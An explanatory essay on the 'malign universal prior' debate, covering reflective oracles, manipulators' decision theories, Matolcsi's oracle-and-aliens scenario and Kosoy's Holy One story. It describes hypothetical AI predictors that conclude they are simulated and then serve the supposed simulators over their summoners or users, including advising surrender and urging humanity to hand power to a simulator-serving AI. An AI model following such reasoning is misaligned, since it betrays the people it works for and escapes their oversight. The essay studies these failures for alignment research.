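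nostalgebraist replied that this works only if a small error has a small effect. Air has very little viscosity, so it might seem safe to ignore it when calculating the flow around a wing. But even a little viscosity creates a thin layer of slower air next to the surface, called a boundary layer. A theory that sets the viscosity to exactly zero has no such layer, and it predicts that a body moving steadily through air meets no drag at all. Mathematicians call this a singular perturbation: the answer for an error of zero is nothing like the answer for an error that is merely tiny.

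Self-reference could have the same effect. If the programs inside the prior could consult it exactly, the same prior would appear at every level, and studying it once would be enough. If they can only approximate it, the approximation contains programs that use a coarser approximation, and so on. The result at the top level depends on the whole series, and nostalgebraist had no idea whether the series converges.

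A toy calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose each level adds an error of 1%, and errors from the level below are multiplied by r on the way up. The total is

1% × (1 + r + r² + …).

If r is one half, the errors never add up to more than 2%. If r is 2, they exceed 100% after seven levels.

The defender thought that the errors would probably shrink. A chess program has to consider what its opponent thinks about its plans, but one common method plays surprisingly well even if it treats both sides as moving at random after the first few moves, because errors deep in the search have little effect on the choice at the top. This makes the idealisation a reasonable starting point. However, a chess player wants to win, while a civilisation might want to prove a forecast wrong. If it acts against every forecast, the full error is passed upwards each time.

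Another commenter mostly agreed with nostalgebraist, but thought the problem was a confused hypothetical rather than a wrong argument. Whether the prior is malign depends on how the user accesses something uncomputable, or on what kind of approximation they have.

### Reflective oracles

One way to make the hypothetical precise is to let the programs ask about one another. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can't include a predictor as powerful as itself among its hypotheses, because the hypotheses are computable and the predictor isn't. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, called this a "pretty fundamental flaw", since the real world does contain other reasoners. (AIXI is an idealised agent that chooses its actions using Solomonoff induction.)

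An oracle, in computer science, is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced in *Reflective Oracles*, answers questions about programs that can flip coins and can also consult the oracle itself. A question has the form "Is the probability that this program prints a 1 greater than p?" The oracle has to answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the two are equal. (If a program might run forever without printing anything, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one output or another.)

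The oracle avoids a paradox because it can answer at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's own probability of printing a 1 is above one half, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the program prints a 1 with probability 1 − a.

- If a = 1, the program never prints a 1, so yes is the wrong answer.
- If a = 0, it always prints a 1, so no is the wrong answer.
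- If a is anything in between, the oracle is answering at random, which it may do only when 1 − a is exactly one half. So a must be one half.

A program can also use the oracle to find a probability to any precision, by checking whether it is above one half, then above one quarter or three quarters, and so on. Twenty checks find it to within one in a million. An agent with such an oracle can therefore predict other agents who have it too, without simulating them. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano showed that agents who predict each other this way and use causal decision theory play a Nash equilibrium, in which none could do better by changing only their own strategy.

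Christiano appealed to these oracles in the discussion of Cohen's critique, *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like?*. He said users of the real universal prior can only reason about the manipulators, but in a universe with reflective oracles, one could talk literally about simulations. Neither side would then need more computing power than the other. But nostalgebraist pointed out that giving every program an oracle produces a different prior, so the results may not carry over to the original one.

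Christiano also described a version of the argument that needs no oracle. A user might simulate only the early history of some civilisations, to check whether they commit to manipulating the prior, and then take the results into account when estimating what the prior predicts. He thought this might be the most robust form of the argument.

Even with an oracle, the manipulators may not be able to send the message they want. A critic compared their position to the grandfather paradox. A civilisation that can see a forecast of its own message can write something else, and the only consistent forecast may then be random noise, as it is for a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the civilisation instead writes what the forecast predicts, there can be several consistent answers. For example, a program that prints a 1 whenever the oracle answers yes is consistent with an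 oracle that always answers yes, one that always answers no, and one that flips a fair coin. The oracle's definition doesn't determine which of these it does.

Christiano's defender replied that an oracle can still provide a lot of information when several answers are consistent. If a civilisation has 2^100 possible messages and only two are consistent, the oracle has narrowed them down by 99 bits. The critic at first thought this could happen only if the civilisation ignored the oracle, but conceded that equilibria in ordinary games also narrow down what players do, even though each player's choice depends on the others'. Both wanted a formal model before going further.

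### Universal agents that predict one another

Some recent work supplies part of such a model. A Bayesian player learns to predict her opponents only if she starts by giving some weight to the strategies they actually use, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This is hard to guarantee because her opponents are also choosing the best responses to their own beliefs, and she may have given those responses no weight.

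A short list of strategies can avoid the problem. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose every strategy on the list cooperates until a chosen round or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who is nearly certain that her opponent will start defecting in round 100 does best to start in round 99, and that strategy is also on the list. But if the list contains every computable strategy, the best response to a mixture of them may be uncomputable, and therefore not on the list.

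In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) used reflective oracles to construct a list that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the list. They proved that the players can learn to play well against one another even if nobody knows the rules of the game at the start. Each player repeatedly picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true. The chance that a player's strategy is nearly the best response to the others' then approaches 100%.

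No computer can run these strategies exactly, but one can produce a series of guesses that converges on them. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) had already proved the same of a reflective oracle. As with the prior itself, nobody can tell when the guesses have become accurate. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) notes that agents with reflective oracles need unlimited processing power, so they already know everything that follows from their beliefs.

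So equally powerful reasoners can have consistent beliefs about one another. But these players learn by watching the game. The manipulators never observe the user or find out whether a prediction worked, so the theorem about learning doesn't apply to them. They would need accurate beliefs about the user from the start.

Similarity to the prior's users might help beings foresee how those users will apply it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents who treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else. Their prior favours worlds that contain similar agents, because a shorter program can describe such agents together. For example, if two agents take 300 bits each to describe but have 250 bits in common, describing them together takes 350 bits instead of 600. An agent's own choices are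 therefore evidence about what others will do. A civilisation of manipulators could use this to predict other civilisations like itself, but it would learn less about a user who thinks differently.

Neither side in Christiano's scenario has an oracle. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth notes that rival manipulators may therefore find it hard to coordinate. Any robot people build would also have to approximate Solomonoff induction, and the argument may not apply to the approximation. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

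### What exact history would cost the manipulators

Christiano thought the manipulators' hardest task would be matching the exact history of the user's world, rather than finding users. In his story about humanity's distant future, he thought people would most likely lack the resources to simulate the users' worlds and would have to estimate the data through a scientific project lasting billions of years.

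Even excellent estimates might not be enough for the manipulators to influence the true prior. Suppose the laws of physics determine every one-bit reading from a camera, and the intended model computes them all exactly. The manipulators can only estimate the readings, and get each one right with 99.9% probability. They then lose about 0.0014 bits of weight per reading relative to the intended model. A head start of 100 bits would be gone after about 70,000 readings, and after a trillion readings they would be more than a billion bits behind.

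This is why Christiano conceded that the prior might be harmless on real data. But he didn't think this would protect an agent that only tries to reason about the prior. Such an agent can't run the exact simulation either, so it can't tell whether the manipulators' version of history is exactly right. In its estimate of the prior, the manipulators might keep their whole initial advantage.

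## Why would the manipulators bother, and is what they do a trade?

Matching a user's data takes work, all of which the manipulators do in their own world. Anything they gain from it is in the user's world, which they can never visit or observe.

### What they would gain

Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that the manipulators want resources. If they steer an important decision, the user's civilisation may spend its matter and energy on their goals. Christiano gives the example of a civilisation that values human flourishing and would count flourishing in the user's world as a success. A civilisation that cared only about its own world would have no reason to influence the user's. In Christiano's original post, which nostalgebraist quotes in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the manipulators look for users across the universes they care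 about.

A sceptic asked what beings who can simulate many worlds like ours would want with ours. One answer is that they can gain new resources by steering a user of the prior, whereas simulating a paradise uses up resources they already have.

Christiano's story about humanity's distant future adds another motive. People discover that their physics is a Turing machine with perhaps 22 states. They know Turing machines as a tool that some civilisations use to define a universal prior, not as something deep or natural. The discovery therefore suggests that they exist inside the reasoning of someone who is thinking about such a prior, and who may live in a more important world. They could then try to break out by influencing the prior.

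Some beings might enjoy predicting well, and Xu points out that they might then want the user's world to become more predictable. Manipulators who took over one world could use it to influence further users. Xu thinks this might have a strong effect or none, because a program's weight falls so quickly with its length. A captured world whose program is 20 bits longer than the manipulators' own adds about a millionth to the weight they already have.

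In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth suspects that caring so much about influencing worlds one can't reach is a philosophical mistake. Even if it is, the manipulators lose only about 20 bits if one in a million civilisations makes it. Wyeth's doubt would defeat the argument only if almost every advanced civilisation came to share it. That is more likely if careful thinkers eventually notice the mistake than if such caring is a matter of taste.

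Mikulik questioned why the manipulators would devote many resources to influencing the true prior if they don't expect anyone to act on it. With so many possible worlds, though, some manipulators might do it by mistake.

### Simulated, or only reasoned about

Even a civilisation that cares about the user's world needs some link between what it does and what the user believes. As Christiano told Cohen, the user reasons about the manipulators without simulating them, much as a mathematician can show that a number is even without writing it out.

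So when manipulators write a message, they don't cause the user to believe anything. The user's belief and their message are connected only because the user is trying to work out what their program does. Whether that gives them a reason to write the message depends on their decision theory:

- Under causal decision theory, writing it has no effect on the user. It only uses up resources, so they don't write it.
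- Under evidential decision theory, deciding to write it is evidence that a user who reasons well has concluded that they would. If they want the user to believe this, the decision is good news.
- Under updateless decision theory, they consider the policy of writing such messages. The policy determines both what their program outputs and what a user who reasons correctly concludes about it.

For an evidential reasoner, the effort can be worthwhile even if the decision is only weakly linked to success. If success is worth a million times the effort, the decision only has to raise the chance of success by more than one in a million. For a causal reasoner, the decision doesn't raise that chance at all, so no prize is large enough to justify the effort.

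The strength of the link also depends on the user. Christiano mentions three ways the user's belief might depend on the manipulators' choice. The manipulators might commit early enough for the user to take the commitment into account, their policy might be predictable, or the user might have a reflective oracle to simulate them with. Without any such link, he said, the project would never start. For example, a user who assumes that one civilisation in a thousand lies, without examining any of them individually, will believe the same thing whatever a particular civilisation does.

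Christiano conceded that if only a small fraction of civilisations reason acausally, the manipulators have correspondingly less weight in the prior, and that if none do, the argument fails. He was most unsure whether any sophisticated civilisation would be motivated to manipulate the prior. He expected many people to disagree with him, mainly about the decision theory.

Christiano suggests that manipulators could save effort by choosing at random whether to act. This also makes sense only if the user's beliefs depend on the manipulators' policy. Once the random choice is to act, a manipulator that reasons causally and isn't in a simulation gains nothing by acting.

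### A version with an ordinary causal motive

Christiano thought the most robust version might be the one in which users simulate the early history of civilisations to see what they commit to. This version gives even causal reasoners a motive to commit to manipulation. A civilisation at that stage can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. If it is, its commitment causes the user to expect manipulation, which changes the user's estimate of what the prior predicts.

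Suppose a civilisation thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that it is in a check of this kind. Steering the user would be worth a million units to it, and carrying out the commitment would mean giving up 100. By making the commitment, it gains 1,000 units on average and gives up at most 100. The civilisation doesn't need an unusual decision theory to accept this, but it does have to care about what happens in the user's world.

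The commitment also has to be binding. The user simulates only the early history, so a civilisation that has reached a later stage knows nobody is checking any more. A causal reasoner would then save the 100 units, and a user who foresaw this would ignore the promise. The civilisation would have to build something early on that would carry out the plan regardless, such as a machine it couldn't switch off.

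The causal version also requires the user to keep relying on the prior after discovering that a civilisation plans to manipulate it. This seems to be its weakest part, because users suspicious enough to run the check are probably the most likely to stop trusting the prior.

### Is the effort worth it?

The universal prior ignores running time, but the manipulators can't. X4vier thought that their calculations would take a great deal of computing power. They have to simulate all kinds of worlds to find out which ones they care about and where people use the prior for momentous decisions. They may also have to simulate their own world to find plausible output channels. In return they get what X4vier called a "pretty measly influence over our beliefs". They might prefer to use the computing power for something else they want, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

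Christiano replied that they can do the calculations once and send the results through many channels. Xu makes a similar point about users, saying that the resources required are relatively fixed and there are many other worlds to influence. Suppose the research takes a million units of resources, and each message takes one unit and brings an expected gain worth three. The project breaks even at 500,000 messages, and 10 million messages bring a net gain of 19 million units.

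This reply assumes that the manipulators can reuse most of their work across messages. They can reuse their study of physics, output channels and how civilisations define their priors. But each user has a different history, so the manipulators have to work out the data separately for each one, although they can then send the same data through many channels. Xu acknowledges that this takes more work if a user's decisions depend on precise historical details.

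Christiano also argued that small worlds don't need the resources for any of this, as long as a few very large worlds have them and some of their inhabitants care about small worlds. In his story, a tiny fraction of a civilisation's energies supports a billion billion years of research.

The civilisations that can most easily simulate a user's world also need its resources least. If they want only resources, an exact simulation might use more than they would gain. Their best target is a user whose history is short compared with its future, because they have to simulate events only up to the user's decision but may benefit from everything after it. A young civilisation about to make a choice that affects a large part of its universe fits this description.

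### Rival manipulators

X4vier expected manipulating the prior to bring little influence because many civilisations with similar weights and opposed values would be competing for it. Christiano thought this conceded the point. If few civilisations manipulate the prior, each gets a lot of influence, and if so many do that each gets very little, the prior is already malign. He expected civilisations to keep joining until manipulators had a large majority of the weight.

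For example, suppose each civilisation that tries has the same weight as all the honest hypotheses together, and benefits in proportion to its share of the total weight. Suppose also that full control of the user is worth 100 times the resources an attempt uses. Civilisations will keep joining until there are 99 of them, when a hundredth of the control is worth as much as the resources needed to get it. The honest hypotheses are left with 1% of the weight. But if full control is worth less than twice the resources an attempt uses, no civilisation tries, because even the first would get only half the weight. So Christiano's reply depends on full control being worth much more than the resources an attempt uses.

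The manipulators' motive also depends on a share of the weight being worth having when rivals want the opposite outcome. Xu considers the objection that, for any decision, about as many manipulators will want one outcome as the other. If so, their efforts would cancel out, and they wouldn't try because they could foresee this.

Manipulators that cancelled each other out would still distort the user's forecast. Suppose the intended model predicts a 1, one civilisation also writes a 1, another writes a 0, and each civilisation has a thousand times the intended model's weight. The forecast would then give a 1 a probability of about 50%, when without the civilisations it would have been nearly 100%. Opposition between manipulators protects the user only if they all stay away, but then a civilisation that did try would have no opposition.

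Xu's main answer is that one simple world may have most of the weight, because weight falls exponentially with length. This requires the simplest world's lead in length to be large enough to outweigh all its rivals combined. A lead of ten bits gives it about a thousand times the weight of each rival, which is plenty against a handful of rivals but not against a thousand. The simplest world might also contain several civilisations that disagree. Xu adds that civilisations with different values care about different decisions, so few may compete over any particular one. This seems less likely for a decision about who controls the user's whole future, since almost any manipulator would want to influence that decision.

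Xu suggests that even if 100 worlds with equal weight and different preferences compete for every decision, each could act with 1% probability. Each would then get a hundredth of the resources on average, which might still be worthwhile if the resources are vast.

But this works only if the random choices have a fixed result. The prior includes every possible outcome of a civilisation's coin flips. If all 100 flip coins, each acts on any given user with 1% of its weight, so they are as evenly matched as before. They would need something like a lottery based on the digits of π, so that every version of a civilisation chooses the same users. If each ran its own lottery, about 37% of users would have exactly one manipulator, another 37% none, and 26% several. Sharing one lottery would avoid the clashes, but they would have to agree on it without communicating.

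A civilisation could also cheat by acting every time while the others kept to their 1%. Xu expects civilisations not to cheat, for the reasons behind functional decision theory. In that theory, a relative of updateless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Xu's argument therefore assumes that the rivals reason alike even though they want different things.

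They might instead form a collective that pushes for a compromise. Suppose two equally strong civilisations each have an even chance of gaining full control. Both would do better with a compromise that gives each of them 70% of what full control is worth. Christiano acknowledged that his confidence in such bargains was a minority view. Such a bargain requires each side to work out the other's values and weight and to arrive at the same terms, as does any acausal trade between strangers.

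If they fail, they might still push in a similar direction. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter argued that simulators could have any values, so you can't infer what they want just from believing you are in a simulation. Wyeth replied that if only one world like Adversaria exists, the prior does pick out its values, although they may be hard to work out. If there are many, their values may still have something in common. For instance, all successful manipulators care about worlds other than their own, so most might want a user to preserve resources for later.

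### Deception, threats and offers

The sceptic who asked what such powerful beings would want with our world also asked why they would manipulate people's predictions when they could instead use the possibility of being in a simulation to persuade people. The beings could do either, but the two methods require different things from the user.

**Deception** works on a user who doesn't know about the manipulators or doesn't take them into account. For example, the manipulators could predict a laboratory's experiments correctly for years, then falsely predict that a new machine will cure a disease when it will build something they want. The user hasn't agreed to anything and gets nothing in return, so this isn't a trade.

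**Threats** work on a user who has considered who might be simulating them. In Wyeth's version, the people of Predictoria worry that they are in one of Adversaria's simulations, guess what the simulators would disapprove of, and avoid doing it for fear of punishment. Wyeth compares this to an argument that people should do what God wants because he might otherwise overturn the natural order.

**Offers** also work only if the user thinks about the simulators, but here the simulators reward the user for doing what they want. For example, the simulators might give a simulated civilisation a long and happy future if it builds a copy of their own.

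Manipulators can combine a threat with an offer. In the discussion of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, imagined someone who becomes highly confident of being in a simulation with unpleasant rules. If this person stabs their family, the family will come back to life and they will all go to heaven. Otherwise, the simulators will send them all to hell. Kosoy argued that stabbing the family could then seem to be for their own good, however wrong it feels.

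Threats and offers require the manipulators' program to respond to what the user does, while plain Solomonoff induction only predicts a string. An agent like AIXI also gives each program a record of the agent's actions, and can use the program to predict what it would observe after each possible action. The manipulators' program might predict normal observations if the agent complies and a disaster if it refuses. To the agent, this looks like any other forecast of its actions' consequences. Christiano had thought less about programs with such an input, but said he would be surprised if it made a difference.

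### A trade with a causal decision theorist?

In 2025, a commenter on Wyeth's post proposed treating the problem as one of bad acausal trades. Manipulators in a simpler world are offering the user a fair deal if the universal prior weights worlds by how much they matter, but are running a scam if it gives simpler worlds too much weight.

Suppose the manipulators' program is ten bits shorter than the intended model, so their world has about a thousand times the weight of the user's under the prior. They offer a five-hundredth of their world in return for all of the user's. By those weights, the user gets about twice what they give up. But if the two worlds matter equally, the user has given away a whole world for a five-hundredth of another.

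Wyeth thought this was less of a problem for causal decision theorists. They care about the world they believe they are in, so another world being "more real" gives them no reason to trade with it. If the prior misleads them about which world they are in, experience should correct them.

The commenter argued that causal decision theorists do make acausal trades, and called the opposite view an enormous misconception. Others can influence them acausally, even though they don't try to influence others that way. Suppose a causal reasoner discovers that an alien civilisation has provably promised to run trillions of simulations of her and to reward each copy that does what the aliens want. If she concludes that 99.9% of her copies are in these simulations, she should comply, because doing so will probably cause her to receive the reward.

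Wyeth replied that believing one may be in a simulation is not the same as making an acausal trade. The commenter answered that it is probably the simplest kind of acausal trade, and the only kind available to a causal reasoner, but offered to drop the term if it was causing the disagreement.

Part of the disagreement is about words. As in Matolcsi's proposal for sparing humanity, only the simulators' side of the deal is acausal. The original user gets nothing for complying, so the deal benefits both sides only from the standpoint of a user who doesn't yet know whether she is a copy. Wyeth is right that the user needs only ordinary causal reasoning, but that doesn't protect her if her prior gives the simulations too much probability.

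They also disagreed about whether experience would correct the mistake. The commenter argued that no observation could correct it, because the simulations look exactly like the real world. Wyeth answered that the two stop looking the same when a promised reward doesn't arrive. The commenter replied that it might be too late by then, because the user might already have handed over power or built a copy of the other civilisation.

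Wyeth added that threats may stay credible longer than promises. If a user complies with a threat, the simulators' hypothesis and the honest one both predict that nothing unusual will happen. When nothing does, their relative odds stay the same, and the user never learns whether refusing would have brought punishment.

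## If the prior says we are being simulated, is it wrong?

A user who gives in to a simulator's threat may never learn whether there was a simulator. It therefore matters whether the threat deserved so much weight in the universal prior, and people who accept much of Christiano's argument disagree about that.

On one view, the prior is wrong. Mark Xu's essay calls it strange and its notion of simplicity unintuitive. The prior ignores running time, so beings in an enormous but easily described world get far more weight than most people would give them. The manipulators exploit this distortion, and someone with a better notion of simplicity could ignore them.

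The other view is that the prior is correct. Cole Wyeth leaned toward this view before writing *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. If the best possible method of prediction assigns a high probability to our being in a simulation whose owners will interfere, then everyone should take those owners seriously, and calling their influence an attack makes little sense.

The user can't settle this by introspection. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter suggested that a reasoner could refuse to do what the simulators want, since simulators only simulate reasoners who would give in. Another replied that a decision theory needs a description of the situation, and that this description comes from the prior, which may itself be malign.

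### An honest oracle and a war with aliens

David Matolcsi thinks the universal prior isn't essential to the argument. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), he imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that always gives its best honest prediction of what people will observe after each possible decision. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory. The government asks the oracle how likely the president is to approve, ten years later, of how humanity handled the crisis if it goes to war, and how likely if it gives in.

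Ordinary reasoning favours war, because humanity would almost certainly win and the demands are costly and unjust. But the oracle continues:

1. It is cheap to simulate an oracle at a momentous decision if the simulation contains nothing except the oracle and what it observes. For every real decision of this kind there could be millions of simulated ones, so the oracle is probably in a simulation.
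2. One natural reason to run such simulations is to make real oracles believe they are in one, and so to influence the advice they give.
3. Human values look unusual among the civilisations that probably exist, while the aliens' values look more common. The simulators are therefore more likely to favour the aliens.
4. If the oracle recommends war, such simulators will show it a disapproving president. If it recommends giving in, they will show it an approving one.
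5. Giving in is therefore more likely to lead to approval, and the oracle says so.

Suppose the president would, in the real world, approve with 90% probability after a war and 10% after giving in, and there are a million simulations for every real decision. The oracle then puts the probability of approval at less than one in a million after a war and more than 99.9999% after giving in.

The simulators could steer many other decisions in the same way. Matolcsi suggests that they all share one interest, which is for humanity to hand power to an AI that works out what possible simulators value and serves those values.

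Matolcsi sees two problems with relying on this oracle. The first is that the oracle and the people it advises may have different chances of being in a simulation. In the story, a farmer whose planet is about to pass to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good point if the farmer existed. Suppose that for each real world there are ten full simulations and a million that contain only the oracle. The oracle should put its chance of being in the real world at about one in a million, but the farmer, who knows that he exists, should put his at one in eleven.

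Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake was asking for probabilities at all. The decision affects a large part of the universe if it is made in the real world, while in a simulation that takes little computation it affects only what the simulators have set aside for it. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible should weight each case by how much depends on it. If the real decision matters a billion times as much as each simulated one, the weighted chance of approval is about 90% after a war and 10% after giving in, so the million simulations hardly change the answer.

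On this account, the oracle's probabilities may be correct, and the humans go wrong by acting on them. Matolcsi reasons the same way about a personal case. A curious simulator might want to study someone alone in a room writing about simulations, so Matolcsi's leading guess while writing the essay was that this was happening in a small simulation that would soon end. Yet Matolcsi wouldn't bet $100 that a farewell message from the simulators would appear in the sky, because money is worth most if there are no simulators. Matolcsi advises readers not to change how they live because of the argument.

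Weighting by importance doesn't rule out all influence, since simulators could offer rewards outside the simulation. But it makes influence much harder to gain, because the rewards across all the simulations would have to be worth about as much to the user as the real decision. The simulators would then be giving the user fair value in exchange for the user's world, whereas the oracle in the story gave it away for a few simulations that took little compute.

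### What the simulation argument needs

The first step of the oracle's reasoning comes from the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. This step needs two claims. The first is that far more simulated than unsimulated people are in a position like ours. The second is that, if so, we are probably simulated.

The first claim could be false for several reasons. Simulated people might not be conscious, or simulating them might take too much computing power. Too few civilisations might survive long enough to run such simulations, or too few of the survivors might choose to. Bostrom tries to rule out the first two possibilities, which leaves three options: civilisations rarely survive long enough, those that do rarely run them, or we are probably in one.

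The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has questioned the second claim. Suppose someone wakes in a white room and learns that ten people have woken in such rooms, that nine of them are simulated, and that all ten have a random number on one hand. Her number isn't evidence either way, so she should be about 90% confident that she is simulated. But if she learns that all nine simulated people have tentacles, and she can see that she has human arms, she should be nearly certain that she isn't simulated.

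Carlsmith argues that our situation is more like the second case. Most people's picture of the world starts with what they see around them, such as the particular books on a shelf. Their descendants might run a vast number of historical simulations, but by then nobody will know exactly which books were on the shelf. In that picture, none of the simulated people sees the same shelf, so the shelf is enough to tell the original person apart from them.

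This seems like too easy a way out, and Carlsmith thinks it doesn't defeat a better version of the argument. In some pictures similar to the ordinary one, a simulated person sees exactly those books. If these deserve about as much initial weight as the ordinary picture, the person should take them seriously. Carlsmith is still wary, because it is hard to say which pictures count as similar.

The universal prior supplies the missing weights because it assigns a weight to every program whose output matches the data, including the books. On the first view of the prior, its measure of simplicity is distorted, so these weights don't show how seriously to take the alternatives.

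The oracle's second and third steps go well beyond Bostrom's argument, since they depend on why civilisations run simulations and what they value. One commenter on Matolcsi's essay called it a correct generalisation of the malign prior argument but didn't believe the reasoning applies to people, oracles or Solomonoff induction, because intuitive estimates of description length are so easy to get wrong. Someone replied that the standard simulation argument is still pretty strong, but granted that the further steps are speculative.

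### Where the universal prior comes back in

Matolcsi's story compares the number of real oracles with the number of simulated ones. In an infinite universe there may be infinitely many of both, and then the comparison has no definite answer. To get probabilities, the oracle must assign a weight to every moment of every observer's life, with the weights summing to one.

One proposal starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that all mathematically possible worlds exist. Each world gets more weight the simpler it is to describe, and each moment within a world gets more weight the simpler it is to locate there. As Matolcsi understands it, Solomonoff induction weighs moments in this way, so an oracle with instructions to use it is in the situation that Christiano described. The two versions then differ as follows:

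| | Matolcsi's version | Christiano's version |
|---|---|---|
| Where the simulators probably live | A large world with plenty of computing power | A world with a short description |
| Why their simulations have so much weight | There are a great many of them | There may be only one, but it is easy to locate |

Matolcsi thinks the arguments are otherwise the same and that the technical version has distracted people. It doesn't matter whether civilisations can arise inside very simple Turing machines, or that nobody can compute the prior, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations. The oracle would only have to make reasonable guesses about them.

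Matolcsi's version avoids much of nostalgebraist's objection, because nobody in it has to calculate anything uncomputable. But it loses the large factors that come from differences in program length. If only one civilisation in a million runs such simulations, each of those has to run more than a million for every real decision for simulated decisions to outnumber real ones. Whether any would do so depends on how civilisations behave, which can't be worked out from the mathematics of the prior.

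### Why am I the Holy One?

In a review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy also denied that the prior's measure of simplicity is to blame. Kosoy explained the danger with a story about seven wizards who summon a mind of godlike intelligence, which they call the Holy One, to save their world. Their spell makes it strongly want to help whoever summoned it, and it soon understands the world's physics far better than they do.

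The Holy One still wonders why it is the Holy One and not one of the wizards, a milkmaid or some water in the sea. The laws of physics apply equally to all of them, so they don't explain why it has these particular experiences. To find out, it develops what Kosoy calls metacosmology, the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life tends to want. It finds that many civilisations would have a reason to simulate a world like this one from the Holy One's point of view, which is to make the Holy One conclude that it is in such a simulation.

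The simulation hypothesis doesn't improve on the known laws of physics, but it explains very well why the mind is the Holy One. The mind decides that the simulators are its true summoners and sets out to serve them.

The reasoning applies only to an agent that prefers simple explanations, uses hypotheses that directly predict its own observations, and is intelligent enough to do metacosmology. Kosoy calls an agent with the second feature cartesian. Such an agent's hypotheses must specify an output channel, and the simulators have an advantage because their hypothesis uses fewer bits to specify it.

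Kosoy thinks that any powerful agent needs the first feature, and that counting on an agent to lack the third is dangerous. A robust defence therefore probably has to remove the second. Kosoy and Alexander Appel have proposed a theory meant to do this. Kosoy discussed it in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP.

Kosoy also noticed that the Holy One's conclusion depends on point of view. A milkmaid has much less reason to believe it, because simulators would have little reason to target her. Matolcsi's oracle and farmer disagree in the same way. The two members of each pair could share everything they know and still disagree about whether they are in a simulation.

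That counts against the view that the prior is right, at least for anyone who thinks good reasoners with the same information should agree about the world they share. Kosoy suspects it can be proved that agents who put the physical world first would come to agree, but hasn't proved it.

### A predictor that leaves itself out of the world

Wyeth changed position at a conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University, after talking to Kosoy and several others. Wyeth's reason was close to Kosoy's. Solomonoff induction gives no special weight to hypotheses in which the data go to a machine making predictions, even though we know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it.

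*Embedded Agency* calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove that this dualism causes the failures critics expect. They focus on a version of AIXI that treats its actions and observations as a single sequence drawn from the universal distribution.

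Under Solomonoff induction, then, it is surprising that the data come from a robot's camera, and this needs explaining. One explanation is a world full of simulators who care only about decision makers. Wyeth now thinks the manipulators might exploit this.

In the earlier example, the camera took 190 bits to find, and the manipulators' program was 390 bits long. Suppose a different prior divided each world's weight only among the reasoners in it, and 90 bits were enough to pick out this reasoner. The intended model would then take 300 + 90 = 390 bits, the same as the manipulators' program, which would eliminate their 100-bit advantage.

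Another reviewer of Xu's essay argued from Solomonoff's theorem that the prior is malign only where the world contains the predictor or reacts to its forecasts. In a computable world, the theorem means that beings inside the programs can't keep their influence for ever. But a world that contains a Solomonoff inductor isn't computable, so the theorem doesn't cover it. This argument fits Wyeth's diagnosis, though even in a computable world the theorem doesn't rule out a few disastrous errors before the beings lose their influence.

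Wyeth's comparison between obeying simulators and obeying God rests on an argument for intelligent design, which Wyeth shortens to "I think, therefore God exists." The argument is addressed to someone who thinks of the mind as separate from the physical world. It starts from the premise that you could have been a rock, so it is remarkable that you are a conscious, thinking being. Perhaps another such being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you because you are like him.

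Wyeth at first thought this was a bad argument that Occam's razor and Solomonoff induction would both rule out. The usual reply is that rocks don't wonder why they are rocks, so anyone who asks the question must be a thinker. But that reply doesn't work for Solomonoff induction, because its hypotheses include programs that read their data from a rock.

I think this is the best case for saying that the prior is wrong. The prior mistakenly leaves the predictor out of the world, and a different measure of simplicity wouldn't necessarily correct that. But there could still be simulators even if the prior is wrong. Matolcsi's first step only compares the number of real oracles with the number of simulated ones, so it doesn't depend on any surprise at being a reasoner. Correcting the prior wouldn't make that step stronger or weaker.

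Wyeth still guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, and isn't sure whether the question is purely academic. None of the posts Wyeth published between the end of July 2025 and mid-August 2026 has a title about the malign prior. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), Wyeth treats malign priors as a possibility that the universal distribution is rich enough to express. In the discussion below it, Wyeth describes how a malign hypothesis with too much weight could leave AIXI permanently mistaken about where its rewards come from. AIXI Labs, a safety research group Wyeth helped start in July 2026, still lists how best to model embedded agents among its open questions.

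### When the prior measures how much people count

Some people use the universal prior to measure how much each moment of experience counts, as well as to predict. This view is called UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption". Roughly, a moment's weight depends on the length of the shortest program that simulates a world and then picks that moment out of it. One can read the weight as the probability of finding oneself in that moment, or as how much to care about whoever is in it. Wei Dai came up with the idea in the late 1990s and has since rejected it. Christiano has defended it.

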